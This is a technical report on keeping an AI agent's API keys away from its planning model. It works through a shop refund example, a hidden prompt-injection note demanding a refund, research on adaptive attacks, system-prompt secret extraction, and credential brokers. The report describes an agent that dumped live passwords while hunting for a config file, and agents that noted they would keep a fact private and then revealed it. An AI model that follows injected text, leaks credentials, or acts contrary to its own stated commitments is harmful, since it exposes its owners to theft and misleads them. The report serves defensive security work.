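# Separating an AI agent's credentials and tools from its planning components

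## The parts of an agent and what an attacker can control

In an AI agent, a language model decides what to do next and other software carries out the decision. Companies use agents to answer email, write and run code, query databases and move money. Most of this work requires credentials, which are the passwords, API keys and access tokens that outside services use to identify who is making a request and determine what to allow. An agent also reads a lot of text that its owner did not write, such as web pages, documents and messages from strangers, and this text can change what the model decides. Separating the agent's credentials and tools from its planning components can limit the damage when this happens. The components that a stranger's text can influence should not have access to the credentials themselves, and ideally should not be able to use them without checks.

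The planning components, or *planner*, are everything that helps choose the agent's next step: the language model, its context (the text the model reads on each call) and the *harness*, an ordinary program that calls the model in a loop and turns its output into actions. Published breakdowns are more detailed. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) divides an agent into five layers, from perception to coordination with other agents, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) counts six components. This simpler division is enough to work out who can reach a key, because whatever the agent perceives, remembers or receives from a tool ends up in the same context.

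### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a support agent built from ordinary parts. It reads customers' emails, runs scripts on their attachments in a *sandbox* (a restricted environment for code that the model chooses) and issues refunds through a payments company's API. The shop's API key permits refunds of up to $500 each.

The shop's staff ask the agent to deal with the new complaints. A customer has emailed to say that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The harness assembles the context from the staff's request, a description of each available tool, and the email, then sends it to the model. The model returns text that includes a tool call, which gives the name of the refund tool, an order number and the amount, 40. No money has moved yet, because a tool call is only structured text. The harness parses the call, finds the matching tool and runs its code with those arguments.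 The code builds a web request to the payments service and attaches the API key. The service checks the key, checks the amount against the $500 limit, makes the refund and returns a confirmation. The harness adds the confirmation to the context and calls the model again, and the model drafts a reply to the customer.

The refund needs the payments key at one point only, when the request leaves for the payments service. The model can write a perfectly good tool call without ever having seen the key. That gap is what makes separation possible at all. (The agent has other credentials, of course. The harness needs one to read the mailbox and another to call the model, if an outside company hosts it.)

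An ordinary API key is a *bearer credential*, meaning that it works for whoever presents it. A request to the payments service that carries the key therefore looks the same whether the staff, a customer's email or a thief caused it.

### Text that acts as instructions

In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in what an agent reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Suppose a customer has a $480 television that works. He writes a short complaint and adds a note below it, in white letters, saying that the returns department has inspected the set and that shop policy requires a full refund before any reply. If the model treats the note as fact, its next tool call will issue a refund.

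In conventional software, such as an ordinary web service, the program's code determines what happens, not the data passing through it. In an agent, the model is the control plane, as Forough and colleagues put it, and it decides which tools to call based on the content in its context. Chu describes the same weakness as an inversion of trust. The developer's instructions should have the highest priority, followed by the operator's, the user's, and finally text from the environment, yet harnesses typically feed tool outputs back into the context without marking how little they should be trusted.

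Researchers have tried many ways of teaching models to resist, but most of the reassuring results came from static tests, which run a fixed list of known attack strings. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. Some of the defences addressed jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules, and the others addressed prompt injection, in which the user is a victim. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

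One of these attacks is a search in which a language model rewrites candidate injections, the attacker tries them on the defended system, and the scores guide the next round of rewriting. Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four detector models, which scan text for injections, also failed to stop the search, which succeeded 71% of the time against even the best of them, PIGuard. One injection that got past a detector looked like an ordinary company policy requiring staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. Human attackers in a competition with over 500 participants collectively broke every scenario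 in a subset where the search had a 69% success rate. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each in roughly its original setting. They also gave their attackers generous computing power.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 static attacks had stopped working on frontier models, and that attacks carried over from a public human contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The team, at Google DeepMind, therefore built a stronger attacker from sixteen AI agents in eight groups that share notes and a leaderboard, with at most 320 tries per scenario between them. Each of the 100 scenarios gives the target agent one job, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attack succeeds only if the agent calls an unrelated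 tool, such as one that records blood pressure, with the right arguments. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, resisted the attacks in 87% of scenarios for the first 150 tries and in 66% over the full budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted them in 10%, and three open-weight models in 1% each.

These figures overstate the danger to a finished product in one respect, because the team switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. In a smaller comparison with those defences on, a version of the same attacker succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The test also used harmless target actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than an obvious crime, but this is realistic for the support agent because its job is to issue refunds.

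A shop probably can't rely for long on a stranger getting few tries. An attacker can rehearse on the same model elsewhere, and Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks which earlier researchers trained on one model seem to transfer reasonably well to others. Small success rates also add up over many attempts. If each hostile email had one chance in a thousand of working, independently of the rest, a thousand of them would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A failed attack is also weak evidence that a defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence based on training, describes an adaptive attacker that mostly never found a signal to learn from, and does not count that failure as robustness.

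Designers therefore assume that some injections will succeed, and ask what the attacker would gain. Some evidence suggests that effort is more useful outside the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker. PIGuard, which had blocked every static attack on one model, let 28% of the adaptive attacks succeed, while some defences built into the surrounding system still gave protection.

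### Four levels of attacker

Attackers can also get in by means other than injection. How much a given separation protects depends on what the attacker already controls, and four levels of control cover the cases that matter here. The last column of the table assumes the simplest arrangement, in which the payments key is in the harness's memory.

| Level | What the attacker controls | What that gives against the payments key |
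|---|---|---|
| 1. Text | Words that the model reads: an email, a document, a tool's output | Can prompt refunds; can copy the key only if it enters the context or some tool can read it out |
| 2. Code | A program running in the sandbox or in the harness | In the harness, can read the key; in the sandbox, only if the key is there too or the sandbox leaks |
| 3. Host | The machine's kernel (the core of its operating system) or its administrator account | Can read the memory of any ordinary process, so a separate process for the key does not help |
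| 4. Platform | The cloud provider's management software, or the physical machine | Can read a whole virtual machine from beneath, unless the processor protects its memory |

An attacker can easily get from level 1 to level 2 on this agent, because it runs scripts on attachments. The attacker can inject an instruction telling the model to write a malicious script, or send a malformed attachment that exploits a bug in the program that opens it. Forough and colleagues cite a test in which more than 75% of adversarial shell commands ran successfully on agents without runtime isolation. Whether the attacker can then get from the sandbox to the host depends on how strong the sandbox's isolation is.

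Forough and colleagues distinguish four different attackers: an outsider who can only craft inputs, another tenant on the same cloud hardware, a malicious infrastructure operator, and a compromised fellow agent. Their operator roughly matches level 4, and their outsider matches level 1. They have no separate category for code running inside the sandbox. That makes sense in a survey of hardware protection, but it would leave out most of what containers and separate processes are for.

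A defence against level 4 does not necessarily protect against attacks at lower levels. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a region of a machine whose memory the processor protects even from the operating system, can keep the key from a dishonest cloud operator, but it does not stop the attack using the note under the television complaint. The agent inside the TEE still reads the note and acts on it by issuing the refund, and the hardware executes every step correctly.

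### Copying a key and using it in place

*Disclosure* means that the attacker obtains a copy of the credential, as with a stolen key. *Misuse* means that the attacker gets the agent to use its credential for the attacker's purpose, without copying it, as with the television refund. After disclosure, the attacker can use the key without the agent, from any machine at any hour, until somebody revokes it. A hundred refunds at the limit would come to $50,000, and none would appear in the shop's own logs. With misuse, every refund has to pass through the agent, where the shop can count refunds, delay them, compare them with the order records or switch the agent off.

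A measure that stops disclosure completely can still fail to prevent misuse. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether an adaptive attacker could extract secrets that the testers had given to a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its default safety settings on, all leaked every secret, the first two within 10 rounds. Among nine defence configurations, only a filter in ordinary application code prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can check outgoing text for a specific secret, but it would not stop an agent from issuing a refund on an undamaged television, because the refund contains no secret.

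Misuse without disclosure is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there kept statistics on its own use in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user who had learned the name of the billing file gave that name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The write succeeded because the compiler had permission to modify the file, although the user never did.

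Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the system, and no way to specify which one it meant to use. Adding a check for the one sensitive file would miss the others, and a new system call that let a program switch between its two authorities soon proved inadequate because some programs needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the *capability*, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) had defined as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to a particular object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and could not have directed the output to the billing file because he had no ticket for it.

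The support agent is a confused deputy of the same kind. The shop authorizes it to issue refunds, but it decides whether to issue one partly from what the customer tells it. Capabilities help less here than they did with the compiler. Hardy's compiler could distinguish writes for statistics from writes for the user, and lacked only a way to specify which authority each write should use. A language model under injection may no longer correctly identify whose purpose an action serves. Even a capability limited to one customer's order permits a refund that the customer does not deserve.

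### Least privilege, complete mediation and the trusted computing base

The rest of this report relies on two design principles from the same paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. *Least privilege* means that each program should have only the permissions its job requires. The payments key partly meets this standard because it has a $500 limit. Adding a limit on the daily total would bring it closer, and the sandbox, which only opens attachments, does not need the key at all. *Complete mediation* means that the system must check every access to every protected thing. A careful check on the refund tool does little good if a script in the sandbox can get the key and call the payments service directly.

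Their glossary also defines the structure that both principles suggest, a *protected subsystem*. It keeps its data in its own domain, and other programs can reach that data only by calling the subsystem at fixed entry points. A modern example is a *credential broker*, a program outside the agent that holds keys and attaches them to permitted requests.

The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry defines it more formally as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that enforce a security policy. The idea is easiest to apply to one claim at a time, such as the claim that no email can lead to disclosure of the payments key. If the key is in the model's context, the model is part of the TCB,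 and the results on adaptive attacks are a good reason not to put the model there. If the key is only in the harness's memory, and no tool can read that memory, the model is no longer part of the TCB, but the harness and all its libraries still are. Moving the key to a separate process can remove the harness from the TCB but leaves the kernel. A TEE can also remove the kernel, but leaves the processor and whatever code runs inside the TEE.

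The claim that no email can cause a wrongful refund is harder to support. None of those moves removes the model from the trusted computing base for that claim, because the model still decides who gets the money. The model leaves that base only when something else can block the refund, such as a *policy gate* (a component outside the model that applies fixed rules to each proposed tool call) or a person who reviews the order before the money is sent.

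## How credentials come within the planner's reach

The support agent's planner never needs to see the payments key, but in working agents, keys end up in many places that the planner or its code can read. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) trace how somebody puts a key in a prompt, a source file or a tool's settings, and software then copies it into conversation histories, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Most of these places are meant to store text and make it easy to find later.

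### Ten places to find a key

The table lists ten such places and the lowest attacker level that can get a key from each. Level 1 attackers, who control only text, also need a way to get the answer out, such as an email reply. Attackers at levels 3 and 4 can usually read anything on the agent's machine.

| Where the key is | Lowest attacker level | Why ordinary software tolerated it |
|---|---|---|
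| A prompt that a user pastes it into | 1 | People are used to password fields, which pass the password to one login routine |
| The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | 1 | Settings on a server stay there unless a programmer writes code that sends them out |
| Tool definitions and connection settings | 1 for descriptions that the model reads, 2 for settings that only the harness reads | Only the calling program read them |
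| Saved memory | 1, in later sessions too | Applications read their databases through fixed queries |
| Tool output | 1 | A printed line went to the developer's own screen |
| Error messages | 1 | Engineers needed the detail and were usually the only readers |
| Logs | 2, or 1 if the agent can search them | Only staff read them |
| Environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts) | 2, or 1 if the agent can run commands | They keep keys off the disk, and only the owner's code ran there |
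| Configuration files | 2, or 1 if the agent can read files | File permissions kept other accounts out |
| The cloud metadata service (an address that gives a cloud machine temporary credentials) | 2, or 1 if a web-fetching tool can reach it | Every program on the machine was the owner's |

These practices were tolerable because the programs that could read a key did predictable things with it. An agent chooses each command as it works, and can expose a key without any attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that read entire configuration files across ten sessions of routine work. When it could not find one file, it collected all the machine's environment variables, including live passwords. This is a security vendor's account of one case, but the behaviour is easy to understand, because listing every variable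 is a quick way to find a missing setting.

Saved permissions can also contain keys. When a developer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, not to ask again about a command, it saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password in it. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found public copies of this file in 103,617 code repositories. About 2% of the repositories exposed secrets, 2,539 in total. Claude Code tells Git, the program that tracks code changes, to ignore the file, but that rule is stored on the developer's machine rather than in the project.

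Deleting a key from a file may not remove it from the project's history. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test by GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a mock repository. An agent with ordinary command-line tools found eight of them in every run in which it investigated, even when its instructions never mentioned credentials. It recovered one key that had been deleted one commit after it was added.

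A key pasted into a prompt also reaches the company that runs the model. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) gives a second-hand account of an experiment in which the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing traceable credentials to popular AI services. Third parties later used some of the cloud credentials, but the account doesn't say how many. The four attacker levels don't quite cover people who obtain a key this way, because the levels describe the machine on which the agent runs.

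### Skills that print their keys

Better counts exist for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. In February 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues copied the full list of 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, an open marketplace, and randomly sampled 17,022 of them (*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, 2026).

A program first searched the sample for words and code related to credentials. It kept skills whose instructions mentioned handling or sending a credential, or contained phrases typical of injection or of coaxing users to reveal a key. It also kept skills whose code passed a credential to a function that prints, writes files or contacts the network. That left 3,156 skills. The team ran each one in its own container with Claude Code as the agent and planted mock credentials, marked so that any leak could be traced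 to the skill. Each skill did its advertised job three times normally and three times with an injected instruction in the content it read. Skills that behaved suspiciously in at least two normal runs, or in one attacked run, went to three human reviewers.

The reviewers examined 1,427 skills and compared what each had printed or sent with its documented requirements. They cleared 907, often because the skill had sent a key only to the service that key was for. The other 520, or 3.1% of the full sample, leaked credentials. The reviewers judged 83 of these malicious and 437 careless.

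The carelessly written skills had 1,371 separate problems. In 1,007 cases (73.5%), the skill exposed a credential in its output, usually because the developer had forgotten to remove a debugging line. Another 249 problems were keys written directly into code, documentation or configuration files. In 110 cases the skill passed a key in a command line or web address, where other programs may record it, and in 5 it left a key in a temporary file, cache or similar place.

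A debugging line that prints a credential does little harm when a developer runs the script at a terminal, but a harness adds whatever the script prints to the model's context. One skill for Google Workspace printed its access token and its refresh token, which can be used to obtain new access tokens. If the shop's refund script printed its web request too, the payments key would be in the context when the model read the next customer's email.

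A key can enter the context without reaching an attacker. Chen and colleagues say that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution, but "normal" must include reading hostile content, since 237 of the careless skills leaked under attack and in at most one ordinary run. In 68 skills, code sent credentials straight to an attacker's server. The 3.1% figure may be too low for this marketplace, because the code analysis did not follow keys copied from one variable to another. Developers removed hardcoded keys from 107 repositories, but the keys survived in more than 50 independent copies of the skills.

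### Signing in to the wrong site

Some agents hold passwords so they can sign in to services for their owners. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such agents give those passwords to phishing sites. It simulates the websites of 15 invented services, including banks and shops, on a local machine and gives agents made-up account details. Each phishing page has one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelled domain or a certificate warning, and a matching scenario uses the genuine page.

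In one test, the user supplies a link and asks the agent to sign in. In another, the agent holds the details of every account, and the user only asks it to deal with an inbox containing one message that is either phishing or genuine, along with unrelated messages. The simulator logs everything the agent submits, and the benchmark counts a leak when a submitted value matches one of the made-up details, even if the agent claims to have stopped in time.

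| Model | Leaked when told to sign in | Leaked while handling the inbox | Left genuine inbox requests undone | Recovered safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 1.8% | 63.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 1.8% | 88.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 14.1% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 20.3% | 59.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 40.1% | 44.3% | 13.5% |
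| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7% | about 41% | about 45% | 8.2% |

(The two approximate figures for Llama are averages over the benchmark's four styles of request.)

All seven models leaked credentials in both tests. The rates were lower in the inbox test partly because agents did less. Claude Opus 4.8 left 88.3% of genuine requests undone in that test, compared with 6.6% when the user told it to sign in. Some owners might prefer this, since they had not asked it to sign in to anything. The higher rates in the sign-in test include leaks over an unencrypted connection to the correct address, which is one of the eight warning signs. Sending a password over a connection that others can read is a real mistake, but a less serious one than sending it to a thief. Every model leaked in more than 80% of these cases when told to sign in, and they account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 5's leaks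 in that test.

The last column of the table shows results from a recovery test. The agent receives a phishing email, but the user has a real matter to deal with, and the genuine address is in the agent's records or an earlier email. The agent succeeds if it sends the right password to the genuine site and no account information to the fake one. GPT-5-mini did best, succeeding in 27.7% of 672 cases, but it leaked information in 10.4% and left the rest unfinished. Claude Opus 4.8 never leaked information but also never succeeded. It mostly flagged the problem instead, which is reasonable for an assistant.

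The attacker in these tests is at level 1 and needs only a believable link, not code or an instruction to ignore the rules, because the model determines where the password goes. Ordinary software can easily compare a web address with a stored one, and a credential broker can do this without giving the model the password.

### What NVIDIA's red team found

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes six months of attacks by the company's red team, which breaks into systems to find their weaknesses. The team kept finding the same four failures in the agents it exploited. Anyone on the internal network could use the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, nothing limited its outgoing connections, and it could read secrets in plain text. These observations come without failure rates or the number of agents tested, so they are better evidence of how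 attacks work than of how common the failures are.

The first failure allows misuse even if nobody copies a key. Some agents held one employee's credentials and took requests from any colleague, who could then act with that employee's permissions. The testers could often collect the credentials too. If an agent could run commands, they could get it to list its environment variables. They also found tokens in code repositories, command histories and files where command-line programs store logins. An agent that can only write files is not necessarily safer, because if it changes a file that another program runs at startup, the attacker has moved from level 1 to level 2.

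Limits on outgoing connections slowed the testers down, but they still got several keys through the chat window. They asked the agent to do legitimate-looking jobs that would produce errors. Over several messages, they then led it to "discover" that a secret was causing the errors and to show them the secret.

### Secrecy instructions and output filters

The defence NVIDIA's team saw most often was a system prompt with instructions to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. The team could reliably get past both. Larger tests also give little reason to rely on instructions to keep information secret.

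In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and told the models never to reveal it in any form, including translations, riddles and games. An AI attacker guided by a human got the code from 296 of them. It failed against 50, and the other 17 were unavailable or unsuitable for the test. Many of the models were small or old. The code also had no meaning, and a model might guard something labelled as an API key more carefully.

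Some stronger models have also revealed passwords that they were supposed to protect. In one scenario from *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), the model's context contained a secret from another user's session, and an AI attacker had up to 15 attempts to extract it. The attacker succeeded in 38 of 60 trials against Claude Opus 4.6, 14 against GPT-5.4 and 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one trial Opus refused a direct request for the password, then included it while explaining how to encode a database connection string. The researchers also tried adding a paragraph that told the models to trust the original task over later additions. In a different scenario, where the attacker forged a reviewer's scores, this reduced successful attacks from 13 in 45 trials to none. But the session secret leaked in 18 of 45 trials both with and without the added paragraph.

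Ahmed and colleagues also got mixed results when they told agents to enter account details only on official domains. In the inbox test, GPT-5.6-luna's leak rate fell from 43.8% to 12.5%, but GPT-5-mini's fell only from 19.8% to 15.6%. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate fell from 16.7% to 6.2%, but the share of genuine requests it left undone rose from 31.2% to 87.5%.

These instructions can make a leak less likely, but the model stays in the trusted computing base as long as the secret is in its context. In 1,383 sessions in *AgentTell* (2026), browser agents wrote in their notes that they would not share a private fact, but they revealed it in 784 of those sessions. One agent wrote that it was continuing without sharing the user's subscription plan, and opened the help page for that plan. These secrets were personal facts, and a single click conveys far less than a whole key, but a filter that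 searched the agent's text for the secret would have found nothing to block.

A filter in ordinary code is still more reliable than an instruction. The filter that stopped every leak in the 15,000 attacks described earlier could search for a specific secret, but a general filter can only identify likely keys, usually by a provider's standard prefix or a long run of random characters. Cybernews reports that two popular scanners missed most of the passwords in Claude Code's saved commands, because a password typed after a database option looks like any other word.

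Searching for the exact secret solves that problem, but an attacker can ask the agent to write it backwards, encoded, or one character per message. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues counted only exact copies of their secret code as successes, so an exact filter would have blocked every success they recorded, but an attacker facing that filter would have had a reason to ask for another form. The filter also has to cover every route by which the secret could leave. Scanning all the agent's emails would miss a script in the sandbox that sent the key straight to the attacker's server. Filters are more useful against accidental leaks, where nobody has tried to disguise the key. Chen and colleagues recommend removing recognizable credentials from a skill's output before it enters the context, which would catch many keys printed by forgotten debugging lines.

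## Credential brokers that attach secrets outside the agent

Filters and secrecy instructions try to contain a key that the planner can already reach. A credential broker moves the key out of reach.

### One refund through a broker

Suppose the shop moves its payments key from the harness to a broker on a separate machine. To refund the $40 kettle, the model still returns a tool call, and the refund tool still builds a web request. But the tool now puts a *placeholder*, a made-up string that the payments service would reject, where the key used to go. It then sends the request to the broker.

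The broker first identifies the session, because the shop may run other agents that should not issue refunds. It can do this with a token that the harness received at the start of the session, or use the operating system or network to check where the request came from. It then compares the request with the rules for that session. The host must be the payments service, the method must be POST (the kind of web request that submits data), and the path must be the one for refunds. If any of these is wrong, the broker refuses the request without fetching the key.

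If they all match, the broker fetches the key from its *vault* (an encrypted store), replaces the placeholder with it, and sends the request over an encrypted connection. When the payments service replies, the broker searches the reply for the key, in case the service has repeated the request's headers, and blanks out any copies. It then logs the session, the time, the address and its decision, but not the key, and passes the reply to the refund tool. Real brokers often skip some of these steps, especially searching the reply.

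An attacker who gets the model to reveal everything in its context, or who runs a script that lists the harness's environment variables, now gets at most a placeholder. Disclosure therefore fails at levels 1 and 2, provided that the attacker's code can't read the broker's memory or files. The note under the television complaint works as well as before. The resulting refund request has the right host, method and path, so the broker attaches the key.

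### How much of the request the agent writes

A general forwarding proxy lets the agent write nearly the whole request. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes this arrangement for its coding-agent sandboxes. A proxy on the developer's machine intercepts outgoing requests and, for services it has keys for, adds the key to the appropriate header. The sandbox holds only a dummy value. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) sets up the same arrangement for agents on Google's Gemini API. The main advantage is that existing programs work unchanged. For example, GitHub's command-line program checks for a token before it will run, but it accepts the word "dummy" as one.

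Such a proxy has trouble when the address doesn't show what a request will do. haulos' *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* describes an agent whose token was meant for two repositories. GitHub's ordinary API names the repository in the web address, and requests to a third repository through that API were blocked. GitHub's GraphQL interface instead uses a single address for every request and specifies the repository and action in the body. The developer got an issue posted in the third repository through this interface. The token's own limits didn't prevent this, because GitHub lets any signed-in account open issues in a public repository. An attacker could have put private data in that issue without seeing the token.

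A tool server with its own vault gives the agent less freedom, because the agent only names a tool and fills in its arguments, and the server builds the web request and adds the key. If the shop's server offered a single refund tool that took an order number and an amount, no tool call could reach any other part of the payments API. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools, but MCP does not require the server to store the keys and add them itself. According to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*, credentials in most MCP deployments travel through the agent itself.

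A third kind of broker lets the agent write a request but accepts only requests of a declared type. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, built a prototype, which runs as a separate program on the agent's machine and handles each action in six stages:

1. The agent's side opens a session over a local connection, and the operating system tells the broker which process is at the other end.
2. The agent asks for permission to do one kind of thing with one secret, such as sending POST requests to one path on one host.
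3. A policy engine grants the permission, refuses it or demands further approval. If it grants it, the agent gets a handle, which resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's ticket but works only in this session.
4. The agent sends the handle with the content of its request, a sequence number, a random value that it may use only once, and the time, so that nobody can record the message and send it again.
5. The broker checks the session, the handle's expiry and remaining uses, and the request itself. If everything passes, it adds the secret and carries out the action.
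6. The broker adds the event to a cryptographically chained log, in which later tampering would show.

The agent can also declare a schema for the body of a web request, and the broker rejects any request that doesn't fit. A schema for refunds could require an order number and an amount and forbid every other field. This would have helped with the GraphQL problem, since the broker checks the body, but a false refund would still fit the schema.

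Docker and CapSeal handle SSH, the usual protocol for running commands on remote machines, differently. Docker's sandboxes can forward requests to the developer's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs with them. Code in the sandbox can't read or copy a key, but it can request signatures and so log in wherever the key works and the network rules permit. Jin and colleagues consider this too much access, so their CapSeal broker runs the SSH command itself, after checking it against an approved template and comparing the remote machine's identity with a stored one. Workflows that depend on forwarding would have to change to use CapSeal.

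### What CapSeal's tests measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines, B1 and B2, that gave the agent its secrets directly. They used scripted prompts for ordinary work, attempts to expose a secret, and attempts to use one with a forbidden host, path or command. Each kind of scenario had a web version and an SSH version.

In the web version, the baselines leaked the key in every trial and CapSeal leaked it in none. This is good evidence that the prototype keeps the key out of what the agent sees. It is weaker evidence of resistance to a determined attacker, who would look for flaws in the broker rather than keep questioning an agent that doesn't have the key. In the SSH version, none of the three systems leaked anything, so that comparison can't show a benefit.

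The tests for unauthorized use have the same problem. Neither CapSeal nor the unprotected baselines allowed any in either version, so the result gives no evidence about misuse. The reported 95% confidence interval for these zeros has an upper limit of 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials. All three systems completed all of the ordinary work.

CapSeal added 0.149 milliseconds to the median web request, which took 0.160 milliseconds without a broker and 0.309 with CapSeal, over 500 measured requests per system. It added 0.208 milliseconds to SSH commands. The targets were local and no language model took part, so these figures cover the broker's own checks. A broker on another machine would add network delay, but few users would notice the difference because a model call typically takes seconds.

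### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic released Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on the company's own servers, as a public beta in April 2026. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how the design changed. The first version put the harness, the sandbox and the session log (a record of everything that happened) in one container. Code that Claude wrote ran alongside the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose them. An attacker who obtained them could then start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

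Anthropic's engineers were reluctant to rely only on issuing limited tokens, because that means guessing what an increasingly capable model can't do with them, so they separated the components instead. The harness now runs outside the container and calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. The session log is outside both. If the sandbox crashes, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model and can start another container. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

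Credentials for MCP tools are stored in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls one of these tools, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential and contacts the outside service. The harness never receives the credential either, so the claim that no injection can disclose the credential does not depend on the harness working correctly.

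After the split, the median wait for the model's first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by over 90%. These gains came from starting containers later, not from the vault. In the old design, every session waited while a container started, cloned the repository and fetched pending events, even if the session never ran any code. Now the model can start at once, and the harness requests a container only when a tool call needs one. Anthropic reports percentages rather than times and gives no separate figure for the vault proxy, but the result shows that a separation made partly for security can remove more delay than it adds.

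At first, the vault did not support command-line programs, such as those for managing cloud accounts. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an extension that puts placeholders in the sandbox's environment variables and keeps the real keys outside the sandbox. The owner registers each key with the domains it may be sent to. If the owner chooses the "unrestricted" setting instead, the platform substitutes the real key in requests to any host that the sandbox's network policy permits, according to Anthropic's API reference.

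With that setting and an unrestricted network policy, a script could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and by this description the platform would put the real key in the request. When Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026) examined the beta in April, the network was unrestricted by default and all eight built-in tools ran without approval. Tools from MCP servers required approval by default. Pluto Security calls the vault the platform's strongest security property but notes that it covers only what owners put in it. A key in a system prompt or an attached file is still readable.

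### Where the Git token goes

Anthropic also bundles some credentials with the resource they unlock, such as the access token for a Git repository. When a session starts, the platform uses the token to clone the repository and then, according to Anthropic's engineering post, wires it "into the local git remote", which is the saved address of the shared copy. In ordinary Git, the simplest way to do this is to write the token into the address, which Git stores as plain text in the repository's configuration file. If the platform does this, any program in the sandbox could read the token. Anthropic says the agent can push and pull without ever handling the token, but the agent might still be able to read it.

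hi120ki, in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, takes the sentence to mean that the platform embeds the token in the remote, yet concludes that the sandbox's file system contains no tokens. Under the plain-text reading, both can't be true.

A developer guide titled *Managed Agents*, apparently written by Anthropic but distributed in a third-party software package, gives a different account, in which the token never enters the container. Git traffic goes through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request has left the sandbox, so code in the container can't read it. This is consistent with the engineering post if the saved address leads to the proxy. Anthropic's official documentation, *Accessing GitHub*, says that the platform uses the token to clone and push and that the API never returns it, but doesn't say whether the token enters the sandbox.

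The guide's account is more specific and is probably right about the version it describes. But Pluto Security mentions no attached repository in its tests, so the account still lacks an outside check. An owner could check it by attaching a test repository with a worthless token, having the agent print the remote's address, and searching the disk for the token.

Until then, it makes sense to choose a token whose loss would be tolerable. The official page lists GitHub's broad "repo" permission, which covers every repository the account can use. The guide describes narrower tokens that can only read or write a repository's contents. The choice also matters for misuse, because even a perfect proxy would let a manipulated agent push bad code to the attached repository.

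### What enters an OpenShell sandbox

OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes. NVIDIA's promotional pages seem to conflict on whether keys enter the sandbox. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (March 2026) states that the agent receives credentials as environment variables, but also that agent code never handles the real values. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (June 2026) makes a similar promise, but at the end limits it to language model requests sent through OpenShell's own route.

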